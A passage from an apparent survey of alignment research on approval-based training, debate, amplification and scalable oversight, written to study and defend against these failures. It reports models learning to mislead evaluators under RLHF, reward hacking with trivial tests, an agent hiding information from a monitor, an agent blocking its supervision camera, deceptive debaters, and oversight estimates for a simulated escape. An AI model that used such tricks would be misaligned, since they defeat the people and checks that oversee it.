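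*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's outputs. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could test it. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

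The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained to imitate people's evaluations of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49.

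| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The question-answering models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable programs with fewer of the errors people usually look for.

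Other researchers later examined the code and questioned whether this was ordinary training. They found that the question-answering model had received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage. The average passage had about 5,000 tokens, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward models hadn't received the passage at all, so they could only judge how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers repeated the training, the models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

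The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and reasoning before each answer. This time, accuracy rose with the reward. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it didn't fall during training as it had originally. The missing text therefore reduced accuracy substantially but doesn't fully explain the original result. Because they had limited computing resources, the critics reran only one of the three settings. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

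The original researchers replied that developers with less computing power often have to shorten texts, and people with little time can't check a long article either. The critics accepted that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and said this had already happened in released products trained on users' feedback.

The critique greatly weakens the original experiment as evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. The experiment still shows what can happen when the reward cannot depend on whether an answer is right, as with the laboratory's intricate plan. But the model in the experiment usually lacked the information to answer correctly, so it learned to bluff. The experiment is weaker evidence of how a planner would behave if it had worked out that its plan was bad and could say so.

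The experiment also concerns the gap between immediate and considered approval more than the gap between considered approval and correctness. The correct answers came from three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. Any error those people also made would count as correct, so this kind of experiment cannot measure it.

### Influencing the judge

If a system's reward depends on what someone will conclude later, the system can raise its reward by changing the conclusion. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies this in agents that act on a goal while still learning it.

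In the main example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever career that parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is easy and worth 10 points, while succeeding as a doctor is hard and worth 1. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, a child who wants the most points will ask the mother. The child is then choosing its career, though it seems to be learning which one to pursue. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with.

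A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother also lowers the child's score by one point in either career. A future banker would then get 9 points by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father, and a future doctor would get 0 and 1 respectively. Asking the father is better for both careers, but the child still asks the mother because that leads to being a banker with 9 points instead of a doctor with 1.

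Keeping the expected goal fixed is not enough to prevent manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal and aim for the other side to win. The chance that it ends up aiming for white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still prefers to reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

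Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot change. For instance, if both parents are certain to give the same answer, asking either of them only reveals an answer that was already fixed.

Considered approval is easy to influence because deliberation takes time and involves other people. A planner rewarded according to the staff's verdict after a week could choose which colleague they consult, what evidence they see first and how its summary describes the risks. It may be good at this, since AI systems shifted people's opinions more than elite debaters did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Giving the staff a month instead of a week might help them find flaws, but it would also give the planner more opportunities to influence them.

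A program that only forecasts people's verdicts can still influence them if those people read the forecasts before they deliberate. If they tend to agree with the forecasts, repeated training on their verdicts can favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers can reduce this effect by hiding the forecasts from the people who supply the training data.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the laboratory, developers might reward the planner according to what the staff would have concluded if the planner had never communicated with them. They would need a good estimate of that conclusion that the planner could not influence. The method removes the reward for manipulation but does not make the judgement correct, because the staff would still approve of the intricate plan even if the planner had left them alone.

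### The case for aiming at approval

Approval also has advantages over correctness as a target. Developers can define it by specifying who judges what, for how long and with what information. They can also measure it whenever they are willing to pay for the deliberation, whereas nobody can measure whether the verdict on the intricate plan is correct.

Evans describes an agent that takes the action a person would rate highest after slow judgement, such as five days of thought. He compares this with Paul Christiano's proposal for *approval-directed agents*. The person rating an action can consider its progress on the task, its safety and its long-term effects together. If she wants to be able to stop or correct the agent, she will give low ratings to actions that prevent this. The agent then has a reason to remain correctable even though nobody has fully defined what that means.

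A system that aims to make the right judgement, rather than the one people would approve of, could be harder to correct. Suppose its model of human error wrongly implies that people reject sound plans whenever they are frightened. It might dismiss a frightened person's justified objection as this mistake, and then dismiss any complaint about the dismissal. An approval-directed agent would treat a considered objection as a reason to stop. This protection matters most when the model of human error is new and nobody knows how reliable it is.

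Approval can also limit how far ahead a system optimises. Farquhar and colleagues call their method MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward over a whole episode. At step $i$ of $T$, leaving out any discount for delay, it aims to maximise

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA instead trains the agent to maximise

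$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. It gets no reward for setting up a trick that pays off at a later step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got a high reward by writing correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. A model trained with MONA got a lower reward, but its programs did much better on a separate set of good tests.

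Farquhar and colleagues built two other environments to study this kind of behaviour. In one, an agent reviewing loan applications could secretly encode an applicant's nationality in a summary to get past a monitor. In the other, an agent moving blocks around a grid could obstruct the camera used to supervise it and then score twice. Ordinary training produced the trick in both environments, but MONA did not. The researchers designed these small tests to provoke such tricks, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often developers will need it.

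Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval but not later states or rewards. The agent can therefore still benefit from misleading the overseer about its current action. They say that MONA does not solve sycophancy, in which a single response earns undeserved approval.

How much MONA would help with the intricate plan depends on how the planner produces it. If the planner proposes one step at a time and the staff judge whether each is a sensible way to continue, training doesn't reward the planner for steps whose combined effect only it could foresee. Steps that each pass inspection could still combine harmfully by accident. If the planner submits all the steps as a single action, the staff again have to judge the whole plan at once, and MONA offers no extra protection.

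The method works only if approval does not depend on what actually happens after the agent acts. Farquhar and colleagues found that tricks that take several steps can return when approval depends on these outcomes. This requirement seems to conflict with the hindsight feedback of Liang and colleagues, but developers could get some of the benefits of both by showing the overseer simulated consequences, as long as the agent cannot influence the simulation.

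### What considered approval costs

Aiming at considered approval takes more resources than aiming at immediate approval. Evans wanted systems trained on slow judgements to compete with systems trained on easily collected signals, which means running at a similar speed, needing training sets of similar size and not taking 20 times as long to train. If they can't compete, developers have an incentive to return to immediate approval, which is a worse target.

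Relying on people's approval also means giving up good plans that they can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to leading players at the time, but they later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rated it poorly. AlphaGo could safely ignore human opinion because the rules of Go define winning exactly, but no such rules exist for a research laboratory. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems are not yet dangerous enough to justify the loss of performance, and do not recommend training them with MONA.

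The main risk is that people approve of bad plans even after deliberating. In the four-level example, there could be 250 such plans among 900, or none. The laboratory might accept this risk for plans it can reverse, and learn from the results. It has much less reason to rely on considered approval when a planner searches hard for plans that people will approve of and the results are irreversible.

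A person today can't evaluate the distant future, but she can compare possible versions of herself tomorrow. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking her which one she would trust to decide for her. She might prefer one who has eaten, is unharmed and hasn't been locked in a room. That person then chooses a successor in the same way. After many steps, the last person in the chain, who may understand far more, evaluates the original plan. To prevent the AI from making people easy to please, the person who judges a possible future should not live in it.

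Under this scheme, the AI mainly has to keep people safe, preserve their options and let them keep thinking. Approval is more reliable for these aims than for the intricate plan, because people can usually tell whether they are safe if they get honest answers about the facts. But small errors at each step could accumulate. If each choice of successor had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, and mistakes could not be corrected later, a chain of 100 choices would have about a 37% chance of avoiding any mistake.

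Manipulation could also affect the chain without anyone noticing. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement designed by someone who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, a person decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes her life to making them. Nothing in her deliberation looks wrong, and she approves of the result. They tentatively suggest considering the many other advertisements she might have seen. Almost all the resulting versions of her would dislike the paperclip future, which suggests that manipulation produced the one who likes it. This resembles judging a plan by the share of reasonable idealisation procedures that would lead a person to accept it.

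An unusual conclusion can also be the right one. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most possible atmospheres would slowly make people irrational, and that people can think clearly only in air close to what they breathe now. Averaging people's conclusions over all possible atmospheres would then favour the irrational ones. The researchers therefore propose giving more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to, and changing those conditions slowly where nobody knows how they affect judgement.

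## Extending human deliberation with AI assistance

Considered approval would be a safer target if people caught more mistakes when they deliberated. *Scalable oversight* uses AI assistance to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. A reader who can't follow the intricate plan alone might follow it with help from models that trace its steps, look for flaws or argue about whether a suspected flaw is real. If she then finds the harmful interaction, the plan becomes a deliberation case, and nobody has to extrapolate a verdict on it from other plans.

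Whether people can check a case therefore depends on what help they have. But the AI assistants may have learned to predict approval, so for each method there must be some reason to expect people to judge better with help than without it.

### Splitting a question into parts

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks that people can't evaluate directly. The method builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones.

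*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes $\text{Amp}(M)$ for a person answering a question with access to a model $M$. To decide whether a laboratory plan is safe, the person might ask $M$ narrower questions, such as whether the first stage leaves any solvent behind and whether a later stage tolerates solvent, and then combine the answers. The developers train $M$ to imitate the answers she produces with its help, then repeat the process with the new $M$. If she always asks ten questions, the model first learns to do the work of a person with ten assistants, and then of a person whose ten assistants each have ten assistants. After four rounds it approximates a hierarchy with 10,000 assistants at the lowest level. When further training no longer changes the answers, $M = \text{Amp}(M)$, which is the kind of equilibrium Christiano defined for $J$.

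The final answer is right only if the reader splits the question so that correct answers to the parts determine the answer to the whole. The smallest parts must also be easy enough to answer reliably. Small errors can accumulate over many parts, as they can along a chain of chosen successors. Asking overlapping questions would catch many slips, but not a misunderstanding that affects every part.

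Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in algorithmic environments, where it learned complex behaviours efficiently. These tasks have known decompositions, but it is less clear how many ordinary questions do. Ought studied this in its work on *factored cognition*. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this approach as having a person break a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Ought had teams of people split questions and combine the answers, so it didn't have to wait for capable models.

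The intricate plan is hard to evaluate by splitting it into parts. A plan with 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs of steps and about 166 million groups of three, which models could conceivably check one by one. But it has about $10^{85}$ groups of fifty, which is too many to check. If the harm needs fifty particular steps together, somebody has to know where to look, and that may require an understanding of the whole plan that nobody has.

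However, the parts of a question don't have to match the parts of the plan. An engineer can show that a bridge will carry its load without considering every combination of rivets. Similarly, the staff might ask what is the most contaminant the whole plan could produce. Failing to find a useful split doesn't prove that none exists, and better models might find splits that people would miss.

### Training helpers to evaluate

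*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) outlines *recursive reward modelling*, in which earlier agents help people evaluate later ones. Developers first train simple agents on feedback that people can give unaided. One agent might recalculate sample sizes and another might trace figures to their sources. These agents help the staff judge the research planner's proposals. A reward model learns from the assisted judgements, and the planner trains on the reward model's scores. The planner can then help the staff evaluate something harder. It can discover plans that no assisted person would have written, whereas the simplest version of amplification trains a model to imitate assisted answers.

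The method assumes that a system can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. Someone who can't work out whether a plan is safe can't evaluate the answer "yes" either. They think the assumption holds if the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one.

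The recursion can reach the intricate plan only if every evaluation is easier than the task it supports and every helper is reliable at its own task. If the staff and the first helpers share a misconception, the reward model will learn it and pass it on to the planner. An honest explanation of the plan might also be as long as the plan. Leike and colleagues present their proposal as a research direction that may not succeed.

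### Criticism and false alarms

A simpler kind of help is *critique*, in which a model criticises an output before a person judges it. The reader who spent a day finding the misread standard error could have confirmed it in minutes if a model had pointed to the right page. Critique works if the model finds and reports the flaws that matter, and if people can tell real flaws from invented ones.

The last condition is hard to meet when most plans are sound. Suppose that 20 plans in 100 are flawed, and that the critic finds the flaw in 18 of them but also invents a flaw in 24 of the 80 sound plans. Only 43% of its criticisms are correct, and a reader who accepts them all will reject more sound plans than flawed ones. If she can check each criticism, the critic saves her a lot of work, but a criticism of the intricate plan may be as hard to assess as the plan itself.

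The evidence on AI assistance is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports that CriticGPT, a 2024 model, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a setup in which a weaker model takes the person's place as judge. The judge receives a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict becomes the stronger model's reward. This makes feedback much cheaper, but the critic's argument can also mislead the judge.

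### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue in short turns about a question or proposed action, after which a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent wins only if the other loses, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) gives an example in which two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. The first recommends Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no answer and loses. The judge hears nothing about prices or the weather, but if the loser was skilled and chose its best objection, its other objections would probably have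 failed too.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei compared debate with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who works in a reasonable amount of time and reads one written argument can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct solution is quick to verify. With optimal debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. For instance, a written proof that White wins a chess position might need to cover every reply Black could make. In a debate, the debater arguing for Black picks the reply, and the judge follows only that line.

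The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Agents competed to convince an image classifier that received only a few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

A debate reaches the right verdict only if an honest debater can expose a false claim with feasible effort and the judge recognises that the claim has been exposed. The debaters must also be evenly matched and must not cooperate to fool the judge. The digits experiment provides little evidence about human judges, because its judge was a classifier, which doesn't get bored, flattered or offended.

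### Why debate needs tests on people

Irving and Askell want AI systems to aim for the answer a person would give if her biases were pointed out and she had all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. They identify this with reflective equilibrium. Debate is meant to approximate it by using a real person's ability to follow arguments she couldn't have thought of herself. Whether it succeeds depends on how real people reason, which machine learning theory alone cannot establish.

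Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves judges above some threshold of ability and makes those below it worse, though they call this threshold only an intuition. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out could reach unbiased verdicts, but one who welcomes arguments that flatter her bias would reward the debater who supplies them, and training would produce more of those arguments. Nobody knows which side of the threshold people are on, and the threshold may differ from question to question.

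Majority votes have a similar threshold. A majority vote of eleven independent judges is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

Because the AI systems of 2019 couldn't debate in natural language, Irving and Askell proposed experiments with human debaters. The researchers must know the right answer without the judge knowing it, the wrong answer must be plausible, and the judge must be able to check some facts. The debater arguing for the wrong answer must also be good at lying. Otherwise honesty may win only because the experiment used poor liars, when training could produce much better ones.

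Debate has been tried informally. In one game, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or dog and argued about what it showed, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the dispute to a region so small that one pixel settled it. In a debate between computer scientists, a layperson who heard the whole discussion believed the liar, having misunderstood the question without the honest debater noticing. In another debate, the judge could ask questions, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. These were demonstrations rather than data, but they show that a small change in the rules can matter as much as the quality of the arguments.

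### Experiments with known answers

Sandwiching, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* traces to Ajeya Cotra (2021), lets researchers test AI assistance before models surpass experts. The model's abilities lie between those of ordinary participants and experts. Participants try to get good answers from the model, and experts who took no part in this grade the answers. Researchers can then evaluate answers that the participants can't check, but only while some expert is more capable than the model.

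Debate experiments between 2022 and 2024 also needed an answer key, and their results depended on what the debaters and the judge each knew. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates about passages didn't make judges more accurate in 2022. In 2023, debate did help when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. It beat *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. Work in 2024 found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker model judges in this arrangement, but debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that many human judges went wrong in consultancy because the consultant obscured the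 relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In each experimental condition, about half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Participants chose a statement, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each had three turns of up to 100 words.

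| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, with answers combined by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions was not. Debate therefore seems to correct some mistaken beliefs. But the group that read debates began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement might have happened without help. The percentages imply about 92 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to rule out chance as the reason their final scores differed. Another group's more encouraging result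 was a rise from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, but that gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the debate with other people produced no further gain.

Even the best protocol was wrong about a third of the time. Participants were more accurate when they were more confident. Accuracy was 61.3% across the debate and discussion groups, but 75.0% among the 27.6% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. This suggests that a laboratory could use debate to approve some plans and leave the rest unapproved.

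The results were worse when models acted as judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers can't assume that debate will still help if they replace human judges with cheaper models.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI assistance on a task closer to current practice, deciding whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. They used 1,918 sentences that high-quality raters had labelled. An AI system that searched the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for ordinary raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of those raters.

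People could still improve on the AI because it was more often wrong when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. These sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so giving them to people added about $0.146 \times 10.8 = 1.6$ percentage points, bringing overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, without lowering it where the AI was wrong. With this kind of help and majority voting, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. A one-turn debate between opposing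 versions of the AI's output didn't help.

This is good evidence that people benefit from material they can assess for themselves, and that an AI's conclusion can displace their own judgement. But when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who now had more practice, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7% and the quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting assistance to the people who use it.

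An AI's confidence is useful for dividing up the work only if it is well calibrated. Jain and colleagues could check calibration against their labels, but the intricate plan has no label, so a planner's assistant might be confident and wrong without anyone being able to tell.

### When the judge falls further behind

Assistance that works today could fail as the gap between the judge and the model grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. Like the Bradley-Terry model, Elo converts a difference in scores into a chance of winning, but on a different scale, where a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers had many models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an adversary, and rated each model in each role. They then compared these ratings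 with the models' general Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on competing answers.

In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. With hidden flaws in computer code, by contrast, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. This suggests choosing forms of oversight in which extra ability mostly helps the judge.

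Engels and colleagues also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose the first overseer has a 400-point advantage against an adversary of equal general ability, and the target is 400 points stronger than that overseer. Direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain $0.76^2 \approx 58\%$. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time but the chain only 52%, because every step has to succeed. If the overseer has no advantage against an equally able adversary, adding steps lowers the chance of success.

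For a general gap of 400 points, the researchers estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. The debate estimate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. The debaters in these experiments followed instructions and had not been trained to win, and Chatbot Arena votes measure ability imperfectly. The estimates are therefore more useful as a warning about large gaps than as a forecast for any particular system.

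Training with debate seems more promising. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. With ordinary RLAIF, the judge's accuracy eventually collapsed as the trained model learned to exploit it. With debate, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there for many training steps. This stability is especially useful when developers have no answer key, because they can't see when exploitation begins and stop training in time. Accuracy still levelled off below what training on verified answers achieved, and nobody has shown that the benefit extends to subjects where answers can't be verified.

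### Arguments whose flaw no one can locate

A dishonest debater may be able to win by dividing an easy question into many difficult claims, one of which is false. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to identify the false claim. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose unplanned in earlier experiments. A debater could easily make such an argument about the intricate plan, because each step passes inspection and the harm comes from combining them.

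*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a method in which the debater defending the correct answer can win using only a limited amount of computation. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that people could in principle judge from beginning to end. For software, this would mean documenting why every part of the code works, which would lose much of the efficiency of following a single disputed point.

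*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job so that it never has to find the flaw in the prover's argument. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, gives a probability to each. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

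Suppose the prover's case consists of 100 claims, all of which must be true, and one is false but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 99%. The prover can't identify any of these probabilities as unreasonable, since as far as it can tell each claim has a 1% chance of being the false one. If the estimator treats the claims as independent, the chance that all 100 hold is only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$, and the case fails.

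An honest prover could fail in the same way. If each of the 100 claims really has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole case has a 90% chance, but slightly more cautious estimates of 99% per claim reduce it to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change a little. A programmer can satisfy this by supplying many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them hardly affect the conclusion.

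They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses. The second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments. A 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. If the laboratory's planner had no stable argument for the intricate plan, the protocol would correctly reject it, but it would also reject an excellent plan that nobody could defend with a stable argument.

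These proofs assume that people judge the final small claims correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a person who sometimes carries out a check wrongly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in doing the check, and someone has to supply both rates for each use. If these are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time and five independent rounds at most about 0.2% of the time. If the same misconception affects every round, the rounds aren't independent, and repeating them may achieve very little.

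### Biases that assistance strengthens

Carro and colleagues found that debates strengthened what model judges already believed, much like the amplifier Irving and Askell feared. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief and then showed them debates. In panels of three, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with the correct belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with the mistaken one. However, an instructed belief is not the same as a human prejudice, and with some other models a few of the mistaken judges were corrected.

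Discussion among the judges introduced a bias towards the majority. In panels made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, although this reversal was statistically clear only in larger panels. Diversity helps because judges who make different mistakes can correct one another, but it can't remove a mistake they all share, such as one that every model learned from the same human writing.

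Developers can respond to biased judges by selecting people who judge well, training them, collecting their votes before they talk to each other, and forbidding styles of argument that mislead them. Irving and Askell point out that alignment researchers have more freedom here than most social scientists, because their aim is to get the best judgements out of people, not to describe how people ordinarily behave. They also suggest that a comparison may hold for future systems even when an absolute measurement doesn't. Researchers can't conclude from an experiment that debate will be 90% accurate with much stronger debaters, but they might learn that one format is reliably better than another.

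Participants in the persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied heard one side and rarely noticed false claims, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to point them out. This protection fails when both debaters gain from the same false claim, or when the rebuttal is harder to follow than the claim.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Every accuracy figure above comes from questions with known answers. A debate about whether the intricate plan would contaminate the samples could in principle be checked in the same way, by running a similar plan on a small scale. There is no such check for a debate about whether the laboratory should accept a less accurate trial to spare its participants discomfort. If the staff change their minds after that debate, researchers can measure the change but have no answer key to show whether it was an improvement.

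Researchers can partly test debate even when nobody knows the right verdict. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which economists sent employers about 5,000 CVs that were identical except for names typical of white or African American applicants, and the name affected how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. Researchers could ask whether debate makes judges less sensitive to the name. They could also have debaters of equal skill swap sides, and discard any verdict that changes. A verdict that passes such a test may still be wrong, as with reordering the cases in reflective equilibrium.

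Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary because they are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. A person does know best what she prefers now, but that doesn't make her the best authority on what she would conclude after reflection. And if her conclusion depends on what she happened to read first, there is no single answer to what she would conclude.

Assistance with value judgements may therefore be most useful for separating out the factual questions. Once a debate has established that the intricate plan would ruin the samples, the staff can see without help that they don't want that. Debate would help less with the plan to make people content with much less than they now want, because people might agree about all its consequences and still disagree about whether to carry it out. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to survive reflection.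 They would count a system as aligned if it recognised these disagreements and either chose something acceptable to all sides or left the question for people to discuss further. They think doing nothing is usually safe in the meantime.

### More reversals to learn from

Assistance also produces the data that the familiarity proposal needs. Reversals were rare in the pilot study for Evans's project on slow judgements, and the few that occurred involved mistakes people could find within minutes. With assistance, people can reverse judgements about much harder plans. Each debate records the judgement before and after, along with the argument that made the difference. Where researchers have an answer key, as Carro and colleagues did, they can also count how many reversals introduced an error. These counts would let a learner estimate how reliable assisted reversals are instead of assuming that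 the later judgement is better.

The extra data could be skewed toward flaws that someone can isolate and explain in a few steps, because those are the flaws that debate and amplification reveal. A learner would then get many examples of such flaws and few of flaws that arise from a plan as a whole. It might infer that long plans are dangerous mainly when they contain a bad step, and so misjudge the intricate plan, which has no bad step.

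The error model would also stop being valid as assistance changed. A reader who relies on search results makes different mistakes from one who reads a debate, and Jain and colleagues found that the same help can become harmful as raters improve. Developers would have to record what help each reader had and estimate errors separately for each kind of help.

Better assistance lets people check more, but the same advances let planners write more complicated plans. If the laboratory's assistants learn to trace interactions among a hundred steps while its planner learns to exploit interactions among a thousand, the staff will be able to check many more plans than before but may still be unable to check the planner's new ones.

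## Testing generalisation from checkable to uncheckable cases

If the laboratory's planner remains more capable than its assistants, the staff will have to decide whether to trust a learner's verdict on a plan they can't check. They can instead score the learner on an imitation of the problem in which they know the answers but the learner does not.

For instance, the staff could set aside every plan whose flaw took them a week to find, and train the learner on plans they had settled within a day. For the plans set aside, the learner would be told only that the staff had initially accepted them. The staff would then compare the learner's verdicts on these plans with the considered judgements they had withheld. These are deliberation cases, but the learner has no more information about them than it would have about uncheckable ones. Evans and colleagues hid slow judgements from their learners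 in a similar way, and in sandwiching, experts grade answers that ordinary participants can't.

### A weak supervisor and a stronger student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the fallible human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, many of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels and tested it against the correct answers. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the student is more accurate than its supervisor.

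This could happen because the student has already learned a lot from text. If it already represents the difference between correct and incorrect answers, the labels only have to indicate that this is the difference the researchers care about. But the student could also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, which would make it a kind of approval predictor.

To measure which of these happened, the researchers trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

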